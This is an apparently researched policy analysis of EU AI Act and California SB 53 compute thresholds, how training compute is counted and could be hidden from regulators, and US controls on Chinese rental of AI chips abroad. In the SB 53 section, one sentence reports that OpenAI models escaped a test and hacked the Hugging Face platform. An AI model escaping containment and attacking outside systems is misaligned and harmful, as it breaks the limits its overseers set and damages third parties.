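The EU's AI Act has a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The Act doesn't specify how much training makes a model general-purpose, so the European Commission proposed a figure in its July 2025 *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. Under the guidelines, a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters typically takes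 about that much compute. The Stack reported that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with that amount and another 126 that might have been.

The figure of 10²³ FLOP is only a guide. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose, while an unusually capable model trained with less than 10²³ can be. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, though they don't bind developers and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

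A developer of a general-purpose model must:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities and for companies that build on the model;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training data;
- appoint a representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere.

Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are largely exempt from the first and last of these duties.

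The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and the open-source exemptions no longer apply to it. The developer must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will be reached. The notification gives the total training compute to two significant figures and explains the estimate. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, but it has to prove this, and the duties continue while the Commission decides.

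These duties apply to any developer that places a model on the EU market under its own name, wherever the developer is based. A team in Nairobi that trains a model in Tokyo is covered if it makes the model available in the EU, but not otherwise.

The Act also excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. This exclusion is in tension with the duty to notify the Commission before training ends. 张 (2026), in *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野*, argues that the exclusion leaves unclear whether the other duties, such as testing and incident reporting, apply to a powerful model that a company is still testing and doesn't intend to release.

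### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the Carnegie Endowment, that total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and most duties apply only if the developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. When the law passed, outside analysts thought only a few models were above the compute threshold.

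Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists developers' main duties as publishing a framework for managing risks, publishing transparency reports and reporting critical safety incidents. The law also protects employees who report dangers. As enacted, it gives developers 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

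SB 53 has no equivalent of the EU's notification, so a developer that believes it is below 10²⁶ operations doesn't have to tell California how much training compute it has used. Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, which might have given outside auditors a reason to check the figure.

### Enforcement in December 2026

The European duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for the first year. Models already on the market when the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission can now fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The €15 million limit, which is the relevant one for a small company, is roughly what LARGE, the example customer with 4,096 H100s, pays for its chips over 180 nights.

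On August 24, 2026, the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for developers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September, a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The AI Omnibus, an amending law, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but the Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule.

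In September 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI might have broken California's SB 53 by releasing models without risk assessments it had committed to publish (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Two weeks later, the state's attorney general said his team was looking "very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*). No fine seems to have followed under either law.

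SB 53 may still change. It didn't cover an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked California to strengthen it (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). There is no sign that legislators have changed the compute threshold.

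The federal government hasn't overridden SB 53 either. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes three attempts to displace state AI laws, none of them a statute: an executive order of December 2025 that set up a task force to sue states, a White House framework, and a policy statement proposed by the Federal Trade Commission. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House in July 2026, would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are close to SB 53's main subjects. In November one of its sponsors called for a version that would leave stricter state laws standing. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that no AI bill had reached the House floor by mid-September. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier-AI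 laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

### Estimating a total from hardware

The Commission accepts any estimation method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. One method is the hardware formula that gave LARGE's total. The other starts from the model. For many language models, the total is about

6 × parameters × training tokens

where a token is a word or part of a word. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 14.2 trillion tokens would therefore take about 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the same as LARGE's 180 nights.

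The result of the hardware method depends heavily on the share of peak speed that the chips are assumed to reach. In one of the European Commission's examples, a developer used 370,000 hours on H100s, and the Commission assumed 50% of a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, which gives about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Under the same assumption, LARGE's 5.9 million chip-hours would come to 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the systemic-risk threshold. At the 40% that LARGE achieves, the total is about 16% under the threshold. A developer this close to the threshold needs measurements from its own training, because using another developer's figure could put its estimate on the wrong side.

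Even a careful estimate may not show whether training compute exceeds the threshold. If LARGE reports 8.5 × 10²⁴, the true total could be anywhere from 6.0 × 10²⁴ to 1.1 × 10²⁵ under the 30% margin. Developers must document their assumptions and the uncertainty, so the Commission could at least see how LARGE reached its estimate.

### Which hours count in an interrupted run

Each of LARGE's nights is a separate period in the Commission's calculation, and the idle hours add nothing. If LARGE lost 500 chips at 2am, it would count that night as two periods. If it replaced them with a different type of chip, it would use a weighted average of the chips' peak speeds.

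Some rented hours go into loading software, waiting for a restart or saving a checkpoint. The developer can include these hours and use the lower average speed, or leave them out and use the speed during training. Both methods give the same total. Multiplying all the hours by the higher speed would overstate it, by about a sixth with the Beam model's figures of 21% of peak excluding restarts and 18% including them.

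The guidelines have no express rule for work that is lost in an interruption and then repeated. If a spot machine is interrupted 20 minutes after the last checkpoint, for example, the chips have done 20 minutes of training that is not saved in the model and has to be repeated.

There are good reasons to count those 20 minutes only once. The Commission's general rule covers compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and the lost work contributed nothing. The guidelines also exclude another kind of repeated computation, in which chips recalculate intermediate results to save memory.

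Counting work repeated after a crash only once seems the better reading of the rules, though a cautious developer would count it twice. The hardware formula favors counting it twice, because it covers the total duration of use and doesn't subtract failed stretches. The Commission also wants developers to count discarded samples when they generate private training data, but its reason is that they had to generate all the samples to find the best ones. That reason doesn't apply to crashes, which aren't a necessary part of training a model.

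Counting repeated work usually makes little difference. If a run is interrupted every four hours and saved every half-hour, about 6% of the work is repeated. Without counting that work, LARGE would cross 10²⁵ on about night 226 instead of night 212. Even with hourly interruptions and the best interval between saves, about 13% of the work would be repeated, well inside the 30% margin. A developer that knows when its nightly session will end can save just beforehand and repeat almost nothing.

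### Fine-tuning and later runs

The Commission treats a model as the same model from the start of its main training run onwards, as long as the original developer does the work. Resuming from a checkpoint therefore doesn't start a new count, and neither does fine-tuning after release. If LARGE's 180 nights were followed by another 32 nights of fine-tuning on the same chips, the total would pass 10²⁵ FLOP.

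| Compute spent on | Counts towards 10²⁵? |
|---|---|
| The main training run, in any number of sessions | Yes |
| The developer's own fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private training data, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Training models that the developer then merges into one | Yes |
| Generating training data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Tests that don't improve the model | No |
| Experiments that only teach the researchers something | No |
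| Training a "parent" model, used to teach this one (distillation) | No |

The rule on merging stops developers from avoiding the threshold by splitting training between models and then combining them. If a developer trained two models for 120 nights each on LARGE's chips, at 5.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP apiece, and averaged their weights, the merged model would count as 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Because of the exclusions, an honest developer may be billed for much more computing than it has to declare.

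A developer that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the developer can't find out or estimate the original total, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold, which is 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model and 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for one with systemic risk.

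Duties can apply much earlier under these limits. SMALL, the research project with 64 H100s for 60 nights, would pass the lower limit on night 46. Its duties, such as documenting the new training data, would cover only the modification. LARGE would pass the higher limit on night 71, and the full systemic-risk duties would then apply, because the law presumes that a model derived in this way also carries systemic risk. But if LARGE modified Llama 3.1 405B, whose total training compute can be estimated by outsiders, it could train for all 180 nights without reaching a third of that total.

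### Both schedules under both laws

If SMALL and LARGE each train a new language model and plan to offer it in Europe, the thresholds work out as follows:

| | SMALL (60 nights) | LARGE (180 nights) |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 4.4 × 10²² FLOP | 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| EU guide figure for general-purpose models, 10²³ | Not reached; would take 136 nights | Passed on night 3 |
| EU presumption of systemic risk, 10²⁵ | 0.4% of the threshold | 85%; would take about 212 nights |
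| California, 10²⁶ | 0.04% of the threshold | 8.5%; would take about 2,100 nights |

SMALL probably has no duties under either law. LARGE has to document its model, publish the data summary and follow copyright rules, but it has no systemic-risk duties if it stops training on schedule. Even if it trained long enough to reach California's threshold, most of the duties there would depend on its revenue.

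None of these results would change if the chips ran by day, or if LARGE moved its training from Tokyo to Frankfurt halfway through.

Spot rental makes it harder to determine when a developer should notify the Commission. The Act is based on the assumption that developers plan large training runs and reserve the compute beforehand, so the Commission expects an estimate before training begins. A developer below the threshold must keep tracking its total compute. If LARGE decided on night 150 to continue until night 240, it would know it was going to pass 10²⁵, and its two weeks to notify would start then. A developer that rented from night to night with no fixed end could say it didn't know until night 212. Its deadline would then be night 226, after the model had passed the threshold. The guidelines limit this excuse by requiring a developer to notify the Commission once it can reasonably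 foresee that it is likely to pass the threshold.

### Who could check the total

Suppose LARGE trains for 240 nights, using 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It rents from AWS in Tokyo for the first 180 nights and through a reseller in another country for the last 60. It declares only the Tokyo compute, 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and doesn't notify the Commission.

The Commission has strong powers over LARGE. It can demand documents and information, evaluate the model and, if necessary, get access to it, order changes and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). But these powers are directed at the model's developer, and the Act doesn't require cloud companies to report their customers' training. AWS could confirm 180 nights but would know nothing about the other 60, and the Commission would have no reason to ask a reseller it didn't know about.

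Comparing the two estimation methods exposes a developer that lies about one figure, but not one that leaves the same 60 nights out of both. With access to the model, the Commission could count its parameters, but it would have much more trouble establishing how many tokens the developer used. If the model has 100 billion parameters, the true number is about 18.9 trillion tokens. LARGE could declare 14.2 trillion, which would agree with the bills from Tokyo.

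The Commission would be more likely to learn about the missing nights from a whistleblower. It has opened a channel for whistleblowers, and an employee who managed the second account would know about that account. The Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk because of its abilities, whatever the declared compute total. A model that performed as well as the leading ones would attract attention, though the Commission's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

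California would be in a weaker position because developers don't declare totals there. The state trusts companies' disclosures and lets government bodies verify them, an approach taken from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) support this approach in *Trust but Verify*, but say that California still needs stronger means of evaluation and enough information about serious incidents. For now, California's high threshold makes hidden totals less of a problem, because a developer that needs 10²⁶ operations has to rent on a scale that is hard to conceal, whereas one near 10²⁵ can hide its total by using a second account.

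### Compute as a proxy for capability

Even an accurate total gives only a rough indication of what a model can do. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy", and its own examples show why. A language model with 3.8 billion parameters took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP to train, while one with 600 million took 1.3 × 10²³. Only the smaller model meets the guide figure for general-purpose models.

The most serious difficulty is that more efficient training lets developers get the same abilities from less compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion parameters for each token. The Commission's formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the systemic-risk threshold and well under half of LARGE's total. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that competed with the best American models of the time.

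Distillation has a similar effect. A developer can train a small model on a large model's answers without counting the compute that produced the large model. This exclusion is practical, because a developer often can't know how much compute went into another company's model. But a distilled model can then have abilities that its own compute total doesn't reflect.

Developers can also improve a finished model's performance by letting it compute for longer on each question. Training-compute thresholds do not count this extra computation, and two users of the same model may get very different results depending on how much they use. The omission is large for night-time rental, because LARGE could finish training below 10²⁵ and then run the model on its 4,096 chips every night without adding to its training total.

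Heim and Koessler answer that the threshold is only a first filter, which regulators can apply before there is a model whose abilities they can test. The EU's rules mostly work this way. Developers can argue that a model above the threshold doesn't belong in the category it defines, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold and change it as training becomes more efficient. SB 53 is less flexible, because legislators removed a power that would have let the attorney general adjust its definitions by regulation.

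This answer is convincing for models that the threshold wrongly catches, since their developers have a strong incentive to object, but weaker for models that it wrongly misses. Someone has to notice a capable model below the threshold before the Commission can designate it, and a developer that trained it at night on rented chips has no duty to report it. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁴ would catch DeepSeek-V3 and, on night 22, LARGE, but it would also cover many ordinary models and give the same small staff more totals to check.

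## Chinese companies renting Nvidia chips in third countries

European and Californian laws are based on how much compute goes into a model, while US export controls restrict who may receive a chip. Until November 2026, those controls mostly didn't cover renting, so Chinese companies that couldn't buy Nvidia's most advanced chips rented them lawfully from data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia, Japan and elsewhere.

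### Why renting was not an export

BIS, which runs US export controls, took its position on renting out computing capacity long before anyone trained large AI models. In reply to a letter about grid and cloud computing, BIS (2009) wrote that selling it isn't subject to the export rules, because the provider doesn't send the customer any goods, software or technology. Providers therefore didn't have to ask about a customer's nationality. But sending a customer non-public software could still be an export. Americans also needed a licence for any service they knew would directly help with missiles in certain countries, or with chemical or biological weapons anywhere.

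Some American computers had been exported on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria didn't use them, even remotely. In its reply, BIS dropped this condition for clouds where a customer might use several machines at once and nobody could tell which. The condition would still have covered a machine leased to one customer, but might not have covered spot capacity from a large pool.

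BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to programs that customers use in the cloud without downloading them. Customers send their data to the server and get the results back.

BIS began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. According to the National Law Review, BIS's October 2023 update included a comment that China might get the equivalent of a supercomputer by renting. The update also extended the licence requirement to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary couldn't buy the chips without a licence, but a Malaysian company could buy them and rent them to the subsidiary.

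### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration tried to limit rental by putting conditions on chip sales. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send advanced chips to any country. Companies from 18 allied countries and territories could avoid the licence by making certain promises, including not to rent out enough computing for a company from outside the group to train a frontier model (one with unpublished weights, trained with at least 10²⁶ operations). Buyers in most other countries could get small quantities without a licence, larger ones within a national quota, and more if they accepted security measures. China stayed under the existing, stricter rules.

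The promise about frontier models left room for Chinese companies to rent substantial numbers of advanced chips abroad. LARGE, the example customer with 4,096 H100s, reaches only 8.5% of 10²⁶ operations, so a data centre in Tokyo could have rented to it and kept the promise, even if LARGE were Chinese. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concluded instead that the rule would stop such rentals, except for smaller amounts through intermediaries.

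Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. Two days earlier, BIS told officials not to enforce it, as announced in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). The Trump administration objected that the rule burdened companies and treated dozens of friendly countries as second-tier. BIS promised to issue a regulation formally withdrawing the rule and to replace it.

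On the same day, BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) warned that training a model for a Chinese company could still require a licence if the supplier knew that the model would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS also threatened to add foreign companies that helped with such training to the Entity List, even if they had broken no rule. Ordinary commercial training remained legal.

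A year later, exporters were unsure which parts of the chip rules still applied. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated May 31, confirmed that companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo needed a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world. Genuine data-centre operators could keep using the chips they already had. The guidance covered chip exports but didn't mention rental, which gave Chinese companies abroad another reason to rent.

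### The known cases

Most public knowledge of these rentals comes from newspaper reports that cite unnamed sources. The main cases are below. The B200 and GB300 belong to Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips after the H100's.

| Customer | Place and operator | Chips | Date | Kind of rental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, ByteDance | Singapore and Malaysia, various operators | Unknown | More since April 2025 | Long-term leases |
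| ByteDance | Malaysia, Aolani Cloud | H100s, number unknown | Since February 2025 | Lease |
| ByteDance | Malaysia, Aolani Cloud | About 36,000 B200s | Planned | Cluster built mainly for ByteDance |
| INF Tech | Indonesia, Indosat | 2,304 Blackwells | Reported November 2025 | Chips bought for this customer |
| Tencent | Japan, a local cloud provider | 15,000 B200s | December 2025 | $1.2 billion contract |
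| Tencent | Indonesia, Nscale | About 6,000 GB300s | Reported December 2026 | Planned lease |

TechSpot, summarising the Financial Times, reported that Alibaba and ByteDance had moved part of the training of their latest language models to Southeast Asia. The shift accelerated after Washington tightened controls on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. The two companies usually lease from non-Chinese operators, which keep legal control of the hardware. DeepSeek trained in China because it had built up a large stock of Nvidia chips before the latest bans.

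Aolani Cloud seems to have grown largely around ByteDance. According to The Decoder, investors including Singapore's K3 Ventures set it up in late 2023, with a holding company in the Cayman Islands. Tom's Hardware reported that Aolani had about $100 million of hardware when it planned the new cluster, which would cost about $2.5 billion. It wasn't clear who would pay. ByteDance wanted the chips for research outside China and for its customers abroad.

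INF Tech is a Shanghai start-up that trains AI for finance and science. 3DTested reported that Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company, bought the chips for about $100 million only after securing INF Tech as a customer. Tan, who also describes Tencent's contract in Japan, says 2,300 chips are far too few to train a new frontier model. They could still train a large model. Even if the chips were no faster than H100s, a training run using all of them would pass the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold after about four months of continuous work at 40% of peak speed.

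The most recent deals are Nscale's. EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026) says the British company made agreements worth about $3 billion with Tencent, ByteDance and other Chinese companies, and that some of the agreements are further along than others.

American companies have rented to Chinese customers too. Osawa and Holmes reported in *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips* that Google's and Microsoft's clouds offered Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. Google Cloud also sells spot machines, so a Chinese developer could have used spot capacity this way.

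### How much China rents

In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud*, King (2026) estimated that Chinese companies could be renting from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents, a unit that counts other chips as a number of H100s. For the upper figure, King started with the about 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide between 2022 and 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips left 16 million. Subtracting the chips that American frontier labs use left 11 million, and further deductions left 9 million.

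The lower figure comes from reported deals, and King thinks it is closer to the truth. Renting that much would increase China's access to advanced AI computing by about 60%. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, so renting may supply about as much as smuggling. Both estimates are rough, and King's lower figure may include chips that Chinese companies have arranged to rent but can't use yet.

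### From Kimi K3 to the rush for capacity

In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that scored nearly as high as the latest systems from Anthropic and OpenAI. A senior White House official accused Moonshot of illegally obtaining Nvidia's best hardware and of using such chips remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. It is unknown whether Moonshot leased the chips in Thailand or paid for them by the hour.

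A few days later, BIS's enforcement staff began reviewing how Chinese companies used Nvidia chips abroad. Citing Bloomberg, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that the staff were making two lists of countries: those with black markets that supplied chips to China, and those where Chinese companies used chips remotely. The second list was unusual because remote use was legal, and it was unclear whether BIS had the power to police it. The administration's policy was also inconsistent. It had shelved a draft rule limiting chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand, and President Trump had allowed sales of the H200, an improved H100, to China.

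On November 12, 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese companies were trying to secure capacity abroad before the rules tightened. They feared that a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, would lead to new restrictions. According to the version published in The Business Times, *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), one large Chinese cloud provider had discussed locking in foreign capacity, and other companies had asked data centres about reserving it. Smaller AI labs were considering similar steps in Southeast Asia.

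The Reuters report relies on three unnamed people, as Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) points out. They described discussions and enquiries, not signed contracts. They spoke of reserving capacity, which is the opposite of spot use. A company that fears losing access may prefer to reserve because it hopes new rules will spare existing contracts, and a spot customer has no contract beyond the current session.

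### Leases or part-time use

The large cases are leases or dedicated contracts, and none looks like spot or off-peak use. Tan writes that Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years. These long commitments limit how much of the problem part-time use can explain. Replacing the chip-hours of ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia would take 26 customers the size of LARGE, each renting every night.

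The price of the chips helps explain why operators prefer leases. Indosat paid about $43,000 per chip, or about $1 per chip-hour over five years of continuous rental, before electricity, buildings and staff. If a customer rented the chips for only eight hours a night and they were otherwise idle, the cost would be about $3 per rented chip-hour. An operator that buys hardware for one customer therefore needs that customer to pay for it around the clock. Off-peak rental makes more sense for an owner whose chips already bring in revenue during the day.

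Small rentals are less likely to make the news than billion-dollar leases. Zuhair's *Chinese Engineers Reportedly Accessing NVIDIA’s High-End AI Chips* describes engineers in China who used decentralised rental services, which pool chips from many owners. Nobody seems to have measured how much computing they obtained. A customer the size of SMALL, with 64 H100s, could go unnoticed on such a service.

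A company can also train part-time on chips it already leases. If ByteDance used its Malaysian chips to serve customers by day and train models at night, Aolani's bills wouldn't show the change, as with Runway's night-time research.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), as printed in the Congressional Record, would give BIS clear power over chip rental. Current law lets BIS control exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. The bill would add remote access, which it defines as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from another location. The definition would cover such use only if the Commerce Secretary determined that it could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

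Under the bill, BIS would decide by regulation which items, countries and customers to restrict, as the law firm Freshfields explains in *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026). The bill wouldn't ban anything by itself. BIS would have to keep two congressional committees informed but wouldn't need their approval. Violators could face the same kinds of civil and criminal penalties as illegal exporters.

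The definition of remote access sets no minimum number of chips or hours, so one night on a spot machine could count, as could a seven-year lease. To exclude small customers, BIS would have to write a threshold into its regulations.

An earlier version passed the House in 2024 and stalled in the Senate. The House passed the current bill by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, after a committee had approved it 51 to 0. The Senate has its own, narrower text, which IAPS compares with the House's:

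| | House text | Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran and North Korea |
| Items | Anything under US export jurisdiction | Items on the Commerce Control List, which includes advanced AI chips |
| Services | Any network access | Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) only |
| Kenyan team renting in Tokyo | BIS could restrict it | Outside the bill |
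| Chinese company training on a managed platform | BIS could restrict it | Outside the bill |

In the House debate, Representative Baumgartner, a cosponsor, said the bill covered people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. His description matches the Senate text, but the House text says only "a foreign person". The House text also seems to cover finished software used online, which IAPS notes could let BIS restrict foreigners' access to American AI models as well as to chips.

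Even without the act, BIS has some power over foreign data centres because, as Tan explains, it can attach conditions to the export of the chips they use. It has much less power over data centres in the United States, because selling a chip to an American company there isn't an export. The act would cover both, so a Chinese customer who lost access in Malaysia couldn't rent in Texas instead.

At the end of July, Freshfields thought the bill had a meaningful chance of passing, perhaps as part of the annual defence bill. The bill had not become law by mid-November, and there is no sign that the Senate had passed it by early December. BIS issued its own remote-access rule in November.

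### Whether to allow rental

Supporters of restrictions argue that rental defeats the chip controls. Representative Huizenga said, "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either". King notes that licences to buy H200s reportedly limited each Chinese customer to 75,000 chips, while renting had no limit, even for the more powerful Blackwells. Physical possession still matters for some military uses, such as autonomous weapons. But Tan considers cloud access more than sufficient for training a large model, so rental gives a Chinese developer most of what the controls are meant to deny.

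Restrictions on renting could also strengthen the United States in negotiations, because a licence to buy a somewhat weaker chip is worth less to a Chinese company that can already rent a better one.

Opponents say that the US government can see what Chinese companies do with rented chips, but not with smuggled ones. US intelligence law lets the government collect information about foreigners from American cloud providers. But Tan suspects that Chinese companies prefer third countries partly because the US government can see less there. King knows of no provider that tells the government how much Chinese customers rent, and in August BIS was still working out which countries were involved. The government could learn more without banning the rentals by requiring providers to report these customers.

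The United States could also cut off rented access if China's AI became more threatening, but it has no such power over chips inside China. Tan adds that it can do this only once, so acting too early would waste the option. This power is limited, though, because a customer who loses access keeps every model already trained. ByteDance's planned cluster could complete all of LARGE's 180 nights of training in under a week, even if its chips were no faster than H100s, so the government would have to act quickly to stop a particular model.

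China could also retaliate. When the United States extended export controls to majority-owned subsidiaries of restricted Chinese companies in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, which American industry needs for magnets. The two governments later suspended these measures for a year.

The remaining objection to a ban is that it would help Chinese chipmakers and cloud providers. In Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China’s ByteDance*, Nvidia said the export rules deliberately allow clouds outside restricted countries, and warned that America could lose the rest of Asia after losing the Chinese market. Nvidia profits from these sales, but Tan shares part of its concern and adds that Southeast Asian countries that turned to Chinese chips might also adopt Chinese technical standards.

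China still has few chips to export. Stan (2026) reported in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* that Asian operators first reacted to the November rule by trying to rent their Nvidia chips to American customers.

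## The US remote-access rule of November 2026

Since November 19, 2026, companies have needed a US licence to supply advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre that rents a large amount of computing to Chinese companies. The limit is 12 million TPP (the export-control measure of chip performance), or about 758 H100s. If LARGE were Chinese, its 4,096 H100s would be more than five times the limit, while SMALL's 64 would be under a tenth of it. The harder cases are mid-sized rentals for part of the day and data centres with many small Chinese customers.

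### How a rental comes under export controls

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it took effect at once, but BIS may change it after public comment. The rule doesn't treat renting computing capacity as an export. BIS said in 2009 and 2014 that selling computing over the internet wasn't an export, and according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the new rule narrows that position without entirely overturning it.

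BIS attaches the licence requirement to the chips. Anyone who exports or re-exports advanced chips, or transfers them within a foreign country, needs a licence if they know the chips are for a data centre that will provide more than 12 million TPP to covered companies. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. A Shanghai company's Singapore subsidiary that rents in Tokyo is therefore covered, but a Kenyan company that rents there isn't, even if its engineers are Chinese citizens.

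A data centre can also need a licence for chips it already has. Suppose a Tokyo operator buys 2,000 H100s for Japanese customers and a year later starts renting 1,000 of them to a company in Shanghai. The chips haven't moved, but the change of use counts as a transfer within Japan. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the duty to get a licence applies to whoever has the chips, including an owner who took no part in the original export.

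Building the chips into a foreign-made server doesn't avoid the rule either. US export rules usually don't cover a foreign product with only a small share of American content, but Morrison Foerster says this exception isn't available here.

Read literally, the rule covers every advanced chip going to such a data centre, including chips meant for its other customers. An operator with one large Chinese customer could therefore need a licence for each later delivery. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider serving Chinese customers, and those from the other listed countries, separately from everyone else.

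The rule largely does not cover chips that stay in the United States. The pending Remote Access Security Act would let BIS close this gap.

BIS will decide licence applications for remote access case by case, which is more lenient than its policy on purchases. If a Chinese company wants to buy advanced chips for its own data centre in Malaysia, BIS starts from a presumption of refusal. It won't apply that presumption to a Malaysian operator that wants to rent the same chips to the same company.

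### What 12 million TPP amounts to

The number of chips that fit under the limit depends on their speed.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,403 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | about 758 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | 333 |

H100s usually come in machines of eight, so an operator could rent at most 94 such machines to Chinese customers without passing the limit. The 36,000 B200s that Aolani Cloud plans to install in Malaysia, mainly for ByteDance, come to about 108 times the limit.

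At 40% of peak speed, 758 H100s running around the clock for a year would perform:

758 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × (365 × 24 × 3,600) ≈ 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

At eight hours a day, they would perform a third of that:

758 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × (365 × 8 × 3,600) ≈ 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A Chinese company renting just under the limit would need about 382 days of continuous use, or 1,145 eight-hour nights, to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. With 8-bit training at the same share of peak, it could perform 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year of continuous use, and the TPP would stay the same.

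BIS says it wants to keep Chinese companies from using foreign data centres at a level of computing power that can train or run advanced models. The limit achieves this for the largest models. Training one the size of Llama 3.1 405B on 758 H100s would take about four years. But DeepSeek-V3's training run, which used 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would take about four months of continuous use, or 378 nights. A company can therefore train a substantial model abroad without anyone needing a licence, though part-time use makes this slow.

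### Renting for part of the day

TPP does not depend on hours of use. BIS's summary of the rule gives no conversion for part-time use, and Morrison Foerster's description of the limit does not mention hours. An operator could count a nightly rental in full or average it over some period. The three examples in the table show that this choice matters a great deal. The middle column shows a customer who rents 1,500 H100s for eight hours every night of the year.

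| TPP, against a limit of 12 million | SMALL | 1,500 H100s | LARGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted in full | 1.0 million | 23.7 million | 64.8 million |
| Averaged over each day of use | 0.3 million | 7.9 million | 21.6 million |
| Averaged over a year | 0.06 million | 7.9 million | 10.7 million |

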